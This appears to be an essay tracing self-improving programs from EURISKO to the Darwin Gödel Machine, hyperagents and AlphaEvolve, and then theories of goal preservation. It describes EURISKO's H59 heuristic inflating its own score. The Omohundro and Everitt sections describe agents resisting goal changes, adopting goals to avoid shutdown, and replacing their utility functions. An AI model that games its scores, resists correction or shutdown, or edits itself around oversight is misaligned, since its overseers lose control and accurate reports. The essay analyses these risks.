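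In one case that Lenat followed in detail, a heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. EURISKO therefore copied H12 and replaced AND with OR in the copy's quick test of whether the rule might be relevant. The copy passed this test much more often than H12 but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another forbade generalising the quick test. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked, and the rule against replacing AND with OR survived.

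This is a change to the procedure that makes later changes. Lenat also stored EURISKO's main control loop as frames so that the program could improve it, but he reported that its attempts always produced bugs.

The new heuristics were fairly modest. Over about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand concepts and kept 200, of which 11 were valuable heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. None of the 11 was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had left little to find in those fields, or that he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

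EURISKO also modified its own code. Lisp, the language Lenat used, has two tests of sameness. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, and the slower EQUAL checks whether their contents match. EURISKO found from examples that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and began replacing EQUAL with EQ in its own functions to save time. A few substitutions were improvements, but most introduced bugs, because two separate copies of the same list pass EQUAL but fail EQ. Lenat concluded that a random change to a large program usually breaks it. EURISKO's changes succeeded only in functions that he had already divided into small labelled parts.

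An online encyclopedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox calls EURISKO one of the first recursively self-improving systems, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed it in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. EURISKO's design fits that description, but it is harder to say whether its performance did, because Lenat gave no measurements of whether each batch of heuristics made the next one better or quicker to find.

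### A fleet of rocks

EURISKO became famous for winning a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, based on the game Traveller, each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules filled about 200 pages. Battles needed little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which allowed about 10^50 designs.

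Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and listed the differences between winner and loser. It then proposed several design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that each obeyed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The changes were random at first, but EURISKO soon developed rules that favoured more ships, smaller ships and thicker armour.

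The fleet for the 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, had 96 ships. The full list in Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) shows that 75 of them belonged to one slow, heavily armoured class. Their hulls were cheap because they were hollowed-out asteroids, and the ships carried many small missile weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 giant ships, each with one enormous gun.

Such a gun could destroy any ship it hit, but only one at a time. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left the opponent with 15 ships and EURISKO with 81. After the second exchange, the opponent had 11 and EURISKO had 70. After the fourth, the opponent had 1 and EURISKO had 46.

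Other parts of the design depended on quirks in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 370 people dropped to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, which made the first hit harmless. When a tiny unarmed boat was the only survivor of a bad fleet, EURISKO also found that the boat was too agile for normal ships to hit. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that such a boat could hold the line for as long as the rest of the fleet needed for repairs. The opponent did some calculations and resigned.

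The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat wrote that the first victory had made EURISKO the ranking player in the United States. Hobby Pages notes that there were three national tournaments in 1981, each with a different winner, and no play-off between the winners.

### Lenat's share of the victory

EURISKO used about 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets. Roughly every 12 hours, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone".

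Some later readers give the program even less credit. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suggests that Lenat himself won the tournament, using EURISKO for simulations that would have been tedious by hand. Computing alone was evidently not enough, because the game's own designers had run a linear programming model and concluded that about 20 giant ships was best. But linear models are poorly suited to finding loopholes, which often come from sudden jumps such as the one in the crew rule. The runner-up in 1981 also brought a fleet of fairly small, heavily armoured ships, apparently designed without EURISKO, and Hobby Pages judges that it too would have beaten every conventional fleet. EURISKO could be compared with a program that used the same battle simulator and an ordinary search, with no heuristics about heuristics. Until someone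 does this, the wins are good evidence that simulating many battles helps, but only weak evidence for self-improvement.

Lenat's own later account also conflicts with his 1983 paper. In a text reproduced in *Rules and Game Conventions*, he described the first fleet as small ships with "absolutely no defense and no mobility". The paper is probably more reliable, because it dates from soon after the event and agrees with the published ship list. It also agrees with Housman (1982), who was working on the new rules and wrote in a draft, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had been the surprise winners.

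### Designing chips

Lenat considered chip design his most promising field. He and James Gibbons, a Stanford professor of electronics, used EURISKO to look for components that could be stacked in three dimensions. The program combined regions of metal and semiconductor, worked out what the result would do, and kept it if it did something useful with less space or power. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

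Eurisko soon rediscovered the standard transistor and the silicon diode. Lenat explained that both were short expressions in the language he had defined for describing devices. Later, heuristics that favoured symmetry led to a new device that computed two logical functions, NAND and OR, at the same time using only seven small regions of material. Gibbons had steered the work by moving it to a more abstract level of description, so the results again came from a person and a program together. The new device is better evidence than the tournament fleets that the method could find something useful outside a game, though the 1983 paper describes only a design and reports no tests of a manufactured chip.

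### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of a possible 1,000. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see what made it so useful. After watching it run, he found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose ten heuristics each make ten good discoveries and get a point for each one, so each has 10 points. An eleventh heuristic that adds its name to every discovery has 100 points without having found anything. A program that favours high scores will run that heuristic more often and make more rules like it.

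EURISKO kept whatever raised a recorded number. Its rules could raise that number by doing the work it was meant to measure or by writing to the record directly, which was much easier. H59 could therefore write to the record without any aim of deceiving anyone. Samuel had avoided this problem in his draughts program by keeping the piece count where the learning process could not change it.

EURISKO's rules could initially change any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat wrote, so he found this kind of fault very hard to prevent. He eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. He had wanted everything in the system to be open to revision, but gave up part of that to keep its scores meaningful.

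Protecting the score does not ensure that it measures the right thing. EURISKO could not change the tournament rules, but it still found ways to satisfy them that their designers had never intended. Lenat was happy with those because he wanted to win a tournament and was not trying to learn about naval warfare. A navy that used the same program to plan real ships would have got crews of 101, with no practical reason for that number.

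H59 was also easy to catch because its score was conspicuously high, Lenat could read the rule, and he checked the program every day. A heuristic that credited itself with one discovery in twenty might have lasted much longer. The case rests on a single report by Lenat, but the mechanism is simple enough to need little more evidence.

### Why small changes worked

When Lenat first let EURISKO's heuristics modify other heuristics, the results were terrible. These failures eventually led him to a different view of AM. He and Brown presented their explanation at a conference in 1983 and published a longer version in 1984.

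AM changed short pieces of Lisp and then checked what mathematics they described, though it had seemed to explore the mathematical ideas themselves. Lenat gave the example of a "set of sets", which AM defined with two conditions, that the thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM discovered "same length" through a similarly small edit, the removal of one condition.

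Such edits worked because Lisp grew out of mathematics, and common mathematical ideas have very short definitions in it. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". If so, much of AM's inductive bias was in its programming language, and neither Lenat nor his readers had thought to look for it there.

The same explanation accounts for the decline. AM built new concepts out of old ones, so its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Suppose one edit in three to a short definition gives something meaningful. If a longer definition needs three such edits at once before it makes sense again, the rate falls to one in 27. Minsky had described this difficulty in 1961 as the mesa phenomenon. The problem was worse for heuristics, because their conditions or actions often took more than a page of code.

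Lenat solved this problem by dividing each heuristic among dozens of slots. Many rules printed a message near the end, for instance, so he created a slot for final messages and moved that code into it. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and small edits began to produce sensible heuristics again. EURISKO also created slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

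This changes the explanation of why AM stopped. Better heuristics would have helped, but a self-improving program of this kind must also keep revising the language in which it describes things, or its own progress makes further progress harder. EURISKO began to do this by adding new slots. But Lenat did most of the redesign himself over several years, so EURISKO is weaker evidence that a program can revise its language alone.

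### What the published account left out

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AI researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas in them, which gave others nothing firm to build on. They used Lenat's program AM as an example. They found its techniques obscure despite its impressive performance, and pointed to places where the published description did not match the program.

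Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, after seeing an early version of the critique. He agreed strongly with the general complaint but wished the critics had chosen another program. He also conceded many of the details. His thesis had listed 243 heuristics as separate rules, but he had coded some groups of them as single large blocks, so in one sense AM had about 150. He insisted that the control procedure was as simple as he had described and that the complexity was inside the rules, some of which contained long passages for writing and testing small Lisp programs. By "hacks" he had meant tricks of this sort, and he denied that they steered AM towards particular mathematical results.

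The reply clears Lenat of having hidden the answers in the program, if one accepts his word. It also makes Ritchie and Hanna's criticism more serious. Lenat later said that AM worked mainly because it edited short Lisp programs, but his readers could not see that part of it. Someone who rebuilt AM from the published heuristics would have left out much of what made it succeed.

Researchers disagreed about how well Lenat had explained AM's results. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Haase was more generous. He said that most AI projects were left alone after a brief moment of fame, and that Lenat was unusual in trying to explain his. Lenat and Brown's explanation is plausible and fits the cases they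 describe, but they arrived at it after the fact. They could have tested it by running AM with the same heuristics and a less suitable language.

### Cyc and the recovered code

In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to give a computer the ordinary knowledge that people take for granted. EURISKO's lack of knowledge had been useful in Traveller, where Lenat thought it left the program with few preconceptions about fleet design. In most other fields it was an obstacle, because a program with little knowledge has few sources of analogy and cannot tell sensible ideas from absurd ones. Cyc's staff wrote facts and rules by hand in a formal language, much as McCarthy had proposed for his advice taker. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat originally meant Cyc to supply knowledge to EURISKO. Like Feigenbaum with DENDRAL, Lenat now put knowledge first, and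 he spent the rest of his career on Cyc.

Lenat did not publish EURISKO's code, and he later said he no longer had a copy. He died in August 2023. That November, White_Flame searched for file names mentioned in the AM thesis and found both AM and EURISKO in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, where a password had protected them during Lenat's lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, then ran EURISKO with almost no changes on a modern revival of its version of Lisp. seveno4's page, *EURISKO*, explains how to compile and start the program but reports no discoveries.

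The recovery shows that EURISKO was a real program that others can study, which answers part of the complaint Ritchie and Hanna made forty years earlier. But it does not yet show what the program could do without Lenat. He ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines, so the files from Stanford may not be the version that won the tournaments, and they cannot reproduce the choices he made each morning. Researchers could now run the recovered code from its starting heuristics, without anyone removing the bad ones, and see whether anything useful survives.

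## Programs that can rewrite all of themselves, 1987–2026

Lenat let EURISKO change any of its own rules, then had to protect part of the program so that its scores stayed meaningful. Jürgen Schmidhuber also wanted a learning program to revise its own method of learning. His 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming to itself, so that it would breed better ways of breeding programs. Each further level would improve the methods of the level below.

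Each extra level requires far more computation. If it takes 1,000 program tests to judge one way of breeding, and 1,000 such judgements to find a better way, the second level needs a million tests and a third needs a billion. However many levels there are, the designer still has to write the top one.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) repeats his claim to have published the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement, which he contrasts with Good's informal speculation. He requires the initial learning algorithm to be written in a universal programming language, with instructions that let it modify itself in any computable way. Even by that standard, EURISKO is an obvious earlier candidate, since it was editing its own Lisp code by 1983.

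### Undoing changes that do not pay

In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed a learner that learns in a single run, without being reset. Its policy, which chooses its actions, is a set of probabilities over programs. Some instructions in those programs change the probabilities, so the policy also controls how it changes itself. An early change may be valuable only because it leads to better changes later, which makes it harder to judge how much each change helped.

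His solution, later called the success-story algorithm, keeps a record of every change and undoes those that have not paid. Let R(t) be the total reward up to step t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the steps at which the surviving changes were made. At each check, the algorithm requires

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

The average reward since each surviving change must be higher than the average since the previous surviving change. Otherwise, the algorithm undoes the latest change to the policy and checks again.

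Suppose the learner has lived for 3,000 steps and has made two changes.

| Measured from | Steps | Reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 3,000 | 600 | 0.20 |
| the first change, at step 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
| the second change, at step 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |

The second change fails because reward has come more slowly since that change than since the first. The algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first, because reward since the first has still come faster than the average over the program's whole run. The algorithm credits the first change with everything that followed it, including any later changes it made possible.

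The method can also keep a useless change, at least until a later check, if the environment happens to become easier just after the change is made. The learner has only one life, so it cannot go back and see what would have happened without the change. Schmidhuber writes that the method worked well in challenging experiments, on computers that cost 100,000 times as much as today's for the same work. He describes the self-modifying code as surrounded by a framework that lets only useful changes survive. The policy could change how it changed itself, but this framework and the reward stayed fixed.

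From 1992 he also designed neural networks that could run and inspect their own learning rules. He treated a network's connection strengths as its program. Because these are real numbers, a standard procedure called gradient descent can calculate which small adjustments should improve the result. Friedberg's Herman had no smooth gradient to follow. Gradient descent itself, however, remains outside the network.

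### How the Gödel machine decides

Unlike the success-story algorithm, which can reject a change only after trying it, the Gödel machine must prove that a change is worth making before making it. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other part searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms, statements it may use without proving them, which describe:

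- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the program's own initial code;
- whatever the designer knows about the environment, which may be only probabilities;
- the rewards, the costs of computing and acting, and the utility to maximise;
- ordinary arithmetic, logic and probability.

A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, because it can include a routine that prints its own code. A typical utility is the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the machine's life, at step T:

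u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The search then goes as follows.

1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them by Levin's method.
2. These programs can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording a fact about the machine's current memory. This prevents them from slipping in an invalid step.
3. A proof-writing program can also put forward a replacement for the machine's software.
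4. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof has the form "u is higher if the machine switches to the replacement at time t than if it keeps its present program".
5. If so, and if time t has not yet passed, it hands control to the replacement.

The replacement may overwrite all the software, including the axioms and the proof searcher, but not the memory that the hardware reserves for the clock and external inputs.

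### In what sense a rewrite is optimal

A machine that accepted any improvement might make a small one that ruled out a larger one later. The Gödel machine avoids this by comparing each change with keeping its present program, which would continue searching for better changes.

For example, suppose a machine has 100,000 steps left and earns one point every ten steps. It has found a replacement program that earns a point every five steps. It can also prove that in 20,000 steps its searcher will find a program that earns a point every two steps. Installing either program takes 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing.

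| Choice | Total points |
|---|---|
| Keep the present program, then install the better one | 41,500 |
| Switch now, and delete the searcher | 19,800 |
| Switch now, and keep the searcher | 43,300 |

Deleting the searcher would nearly double the machine's current rate of reward, but this would be no better than waiting, so the machine cannot prove that it is. It can prove that switching is worthwhile if the replacement keeps the searcher. In other cases the best rewrite may remove the proof searcher, as Schmidhuber's later summary in *2006* (2007) mentions. That could make sense near the end of the machine's life, when further searching would lose more reward than it could gain.

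Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This is almost exactly what the machine had to prove before it switched. Much better programs may still exist that the searcher would never find or could not prove useful. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and if they describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can recommend a harmful rewrite.

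In this design, a single proof replaces the whole stack of levels in the 1987 thesis. A rewrite may affect how the machine makes all its later rewrites, and the proof has to account for those effects because they change the total reward.

### Why useful proofs are so hard to find

Some obstacles are logical. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine must miss some real improvements. Löb's theorem adds a difficulty when a program has to rely on its successor's proofs. Schmidhuber was not very worried by Gödel's limit, because people can't prove those improvements either, and a machine with a limited life faces only a limited number of events.

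The practical obstacles are more serious. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool to a program that uses a language model to write software. The tool may not help, since a testing tool designed for one model may confuse another. To prove that it will help, the machine would need axioms from which it could deduce how the model will behave on future tasks, and nobody knows how to write them. It is much easier to run the program on some tasks and see whether the tool helps.

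Even when a proof exists, the search may take too long, because the running time of Levin's method grows exponentially with the length of the program it has to find. Schmidhuber suggested reusing successful proof-writing programs in later searches, which would help only after the machine had found some.

Some improvements are easy to prove. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine earns the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial program would first spend a very long time preparing. A short proof shows that it should stop preparing and press the lever. The proof is short because simple axioms describe everything that matters in this environment, which is rarely true of problems people want solved.

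*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) states that Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself could not feasibly be implemented until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the agents it describes test their changes or otherwise do without the proof his design required. They revive his aim without the guarantee that made his design distinctive.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version of itself on programming tasks. Its first agent consists of a language model whose parameters never change and Python code that lets the model work on files. The agent has a tool for running commands and an editor that can view or replace only whole files.

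Each round produces a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. OpenAI's o1, a separate language model, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The researchers wanted to keep such agents because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. A search across Minsky's flat-topped hills also needs to keep changes that don't immediately raise the score.

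The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents that score below 100%.

| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
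| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The second agent is the likeliest parent although it is not the best, because the system has not yet tried to build on it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. To save money, they first gave each agent ten tasks, then 50 more if it did well enough. On SWE-bench, an agent that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked in the top two got another 140.

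They also ran versions with one part of the method removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system, best agent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Polyglot scores in the table come from a subset of the tasks. On the whole benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the subset scores overstated the final agent's performance. This is likely whenever a system picks its best agent on the same tasks it uses to report the result.

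The fourth row is the most important for recursive self-improvement. In that version, the agents still improve, but the first agent always writes the changes. That version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so letting improved agents do the rewriting accounted for about 11 of the 30 points. The full system also produced working agents in 51.3% of attempts, compared with 32.5%.

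This is better evidence than Lenat could offer for EURISKO because it isolates the effect of improving the improver, but it is still limited. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while the versions with a fixed improver or no archive cost about $10,000 each, so part of the advantage may come from spending more. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation there. The first agent also had a poor editing tool that was easy to improve. One of the system's changes let agents view selected lines and replace particular pieces of text, which helps with every later edit but is an advantage an agent can gain only once.

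Other changes made the agent try a task several times and had a language model choose the best attempt. The improvements carried over better to other benchmarks than to other models. The best agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, and the best developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the first agent's 20.0%. But with two other language models, the final Polyglot agent beat the first agent by only a little over one point. The researchers concluded that the improvements generalise across models, but these two results support that only weakly.

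### The part that people still wrote

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite their own code, but not the instructions that the language model o1 used to look for improvements. People had written those instructions for programming. The system also relied on the assumption that agents that are better at programming tasks are also better at modifying themselves. This is plausible because self-modification is a programming task, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at modifying itself.

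Ren and colleagues describe a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that relies less on an agent's own score. It estimates an agent's promise from how well the agent's descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may produce excellent descendants.

In March 2026, Jenny Zhang, who had led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and colleagues at Meta and several universities took a different approach in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which they call a hyperagent, and let it edit both. The improving part starts with almost no guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can look through earlier agents and their results to decide what to change.

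They tested it on tasks besides programming. In one, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it had to write a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing formulas to make the robot walk forward, and in the final test they had to write one to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median test scores from five runs of each version.

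| Version | Paper decisions | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The first agent scored 0 on paper decisions because it did not give its answers in the required format. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so the rise from 0 to 0.710 combines learning the format with a more modest gain in judgement. The difference between hyperagents and the version with hand-written instructions is not statistically significant, but the result still shows that a program can replace instructions people had to write for each new subject, and do about as well. On Polyglot, where the original instructions already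 suited the task, hyperagents had no clear advantage.

In one run, the improving part built a memory for its findings, though nobody had told it to keep such records. It recorded that generation 55 had judged papers with 63% accuracy but was too harsh, and that generation 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improving part recorded that the previous change had gone too far, and wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

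### Whether the improver got better

Zhang and colleagues then tested the improving part separately. They froze the improving parts of hyperagents from the earlier runs and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They also carried over each half of the hyperagent by itself.

| What they carried over | Gain in grading score |
|---|---|
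| Neither part | 0.000 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.100 |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is strong evidence that the improving part had learned something useful outside the tasks it was developed on. Newell and Simon's plan for the General Problem Solver needed this kind of transfer, but they never demonstrated it. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because here too the first agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Some of the 0.620 may come from abilities that the language model already had but that earned no score until the improver fixed the format.

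A longer experiment gave a weaker result. After 200 rounds in which the improving part could continue to change, hyperagents that started with earlier improvements scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The earlier learning clearly helped at first, but it has not been shown to raise the level the system eventually reaches. The researchers report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and suggest that the fixed tasks and tests may be why. They do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

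The researchers also let the program choose its own parents. It began by choosing at random, but within a few rounds of every run it had reinvented a standard method of balancing good options against little-tried ones. Its average test score across the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' formula, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

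### Improving other programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) also has language models propose changes to code and keeps those that do well in tests. But it works on a program its user supplies and does not rewrite its own search method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, a language model that alters the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that scores the results. For a scheduling program, the evaluator might simulate a day's jobs and measure how much computing capacity stayed idle.

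*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a way of computing on encrypted data, explains that AlphaEvolve returns only correct, high-scoring programs to its database. The system also keeps some variety among them so that the search does not settle on one design too early. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's uses in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, an operation that language models rely on heavily. AlphaEvolve can therefore speed up work that goes into later AI systems, even though it does not modify itself.

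People do much of the work of defining success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated constraints and finding scores that would guide the system to valid solutions. The score stays fixed during a search, but the experts revise it after seeing the results. A poor evaluator can reward a program that satisfies the formula but fails at the real task, as Samuel feared his draughts program might.

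### What each design leaves fixed

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying policies | the policy, including how it changes itself | the reward and the rule for undoing changes |
| Gödel machine | all its software, after a proof | the hardware, including its clock and input channels |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code | the language model, o1's instructions, the tests and the choice of parents |
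| Hyperagents | the agent's code and its method of improving it | the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
| AlphaEvolve | the program its user supplies | the language models, the search method and, during a run, the evaluator |

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls hyperagents "fully open-ended", which overstates what the main experiments allowed. Zhang and colleagues accept that every real system has some fixed boundary, much as Ashby argued. They kept the tests outside the program's reach partly to stop it from gaming them. Lenat protected some of EURISKO's code for the same reason.

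The frozen language model is probably the most important limit, because it supplies the ideas for each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers thought an agent could in principle rewrite the code that trains its model, but they did not try this because training is expensive. When they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet themselves, the best agent's SWE-bench score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without further rewriting. The first agent scored 19.0% with the newer model, no better than with the old one, so in this case the better model helped only after the code around it had improved.

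## Does a machine that rewrites itself keep its goal?

A machine as free to rewrite itself as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could overwrite the formula that defines its success. Ashby's argument that some part must stay fixed does not guarantee that the formula will be that part. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable machine would usually protect its goal because the goal itself gives it reasons to.

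### Why a changed goal looks worse

A goal-directed machine chooses the actions it expects to serve its goal. If it can edit itself, changing that goal is one of the actions it can choose, and it evaluates the change by the goal it has now. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) points out that a system that altered its goals in the wrong way might then fail to achieve its present ones, which would be disastrous by the standard of those present goals.

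Omohundro's later example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose owner wants it to play draughts as well. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games of chess if nothing changes, but 600 games of chess and 600 of draughts if its owner adds draughts to its goal. The change is better under a goal that counts both games, because total expected wins rise from 1,000 to 1,200. But the robot's present goal counts only chess wins, which would fall from 1,000 to 600, so the robot resists.

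The argument that a self-rewriting machine will keep its goal assumes that the machine has a definite goal, can predict what a changed version of itself would do, and judges that prediction by its present goal. Omohundro called this tendency to keep the goal a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

In a March 2008 talk, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro gave a reason to expect self-improving systems to have definite goals. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it will pay a dollar for each move to a city it prefers, it loses three dollars on every circuit and ends where it began. By a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation only by acting as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expected self-improving systems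 to find and remove such faults in themselves.

A system with circular preferences among three cities can break the circle by dropping any one of its three preferences. Its favourite city will then be Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which preference it drops. The argument for goal preservation applies once the system has a consistent goal. A system with conflicting goals may change them considerably while making them consistent.

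Omohundro also described cases in which a system would change its goal. One involves an odd goal that refers to itself, such as maximising the time for which the stored goal has the value zero. Another is when the goal takes up a lot of memory and the system predicts that part of it will never be used.

A more realistic case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, involves a threat. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will attack the chess robot, and an attack would reduce its wins by 100, so its expected loss is 50 wins. If it visibly adds a desire for revenge to its goal, the chance of an attack falls to 5%. Taking revenge would reduce its wins by another 20, but its expected loss is now only 0.05 × 120 = 6 wins. A system might also accept a new goal if it expected its owner to shut it down otherwise. In each of these cases the system changes its goal because doing so serves its present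 goal, so the reasoning behind the conclusion still holds even though the conclusion does not.

Omohundro thought designers could not avoid the question by forbidding a sufficiently intelligent machine to modify itself. If editing its code would serve its goal, the machine would look for a way around any barrier. Even a machine with a built-in aversion to changing its own code could write a separate, modified program to do the work.

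### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues at the Australian National University put the argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. They hoped to find agents that would not want to make harmful changes to themselves, since it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent from discovering how to make them.

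In one of their models, the agent makes two choices at each step: an ordinary action, and the utility function it will have next. A utility function gives each step a number from 0 to 1, and the agent adds up the numbers with less weight on later steps:

value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of successive steps, and γ is a fraction. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10.

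Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and takes into account that a changed agent will act differently.

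Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. Suppose the agent plays one game per step, γ is 0.9, and it wins 60% of its games when it tries to win. After the replacement, every move gives the same utility, so suppose it plays carelessly and loses every game. Counting from the first game after the decision, the three agents value their options as follows.

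| Agent | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 | replace |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | keep |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever has happened so far, such an agent can never do better than to adopt the constant utility function. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep its easy goal. They linked this incentive to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise reward.

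An ignorant agent has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. This fault was expected in agents whose designers had treated them as separate from their environment, as Hutter did in defining AIXI.

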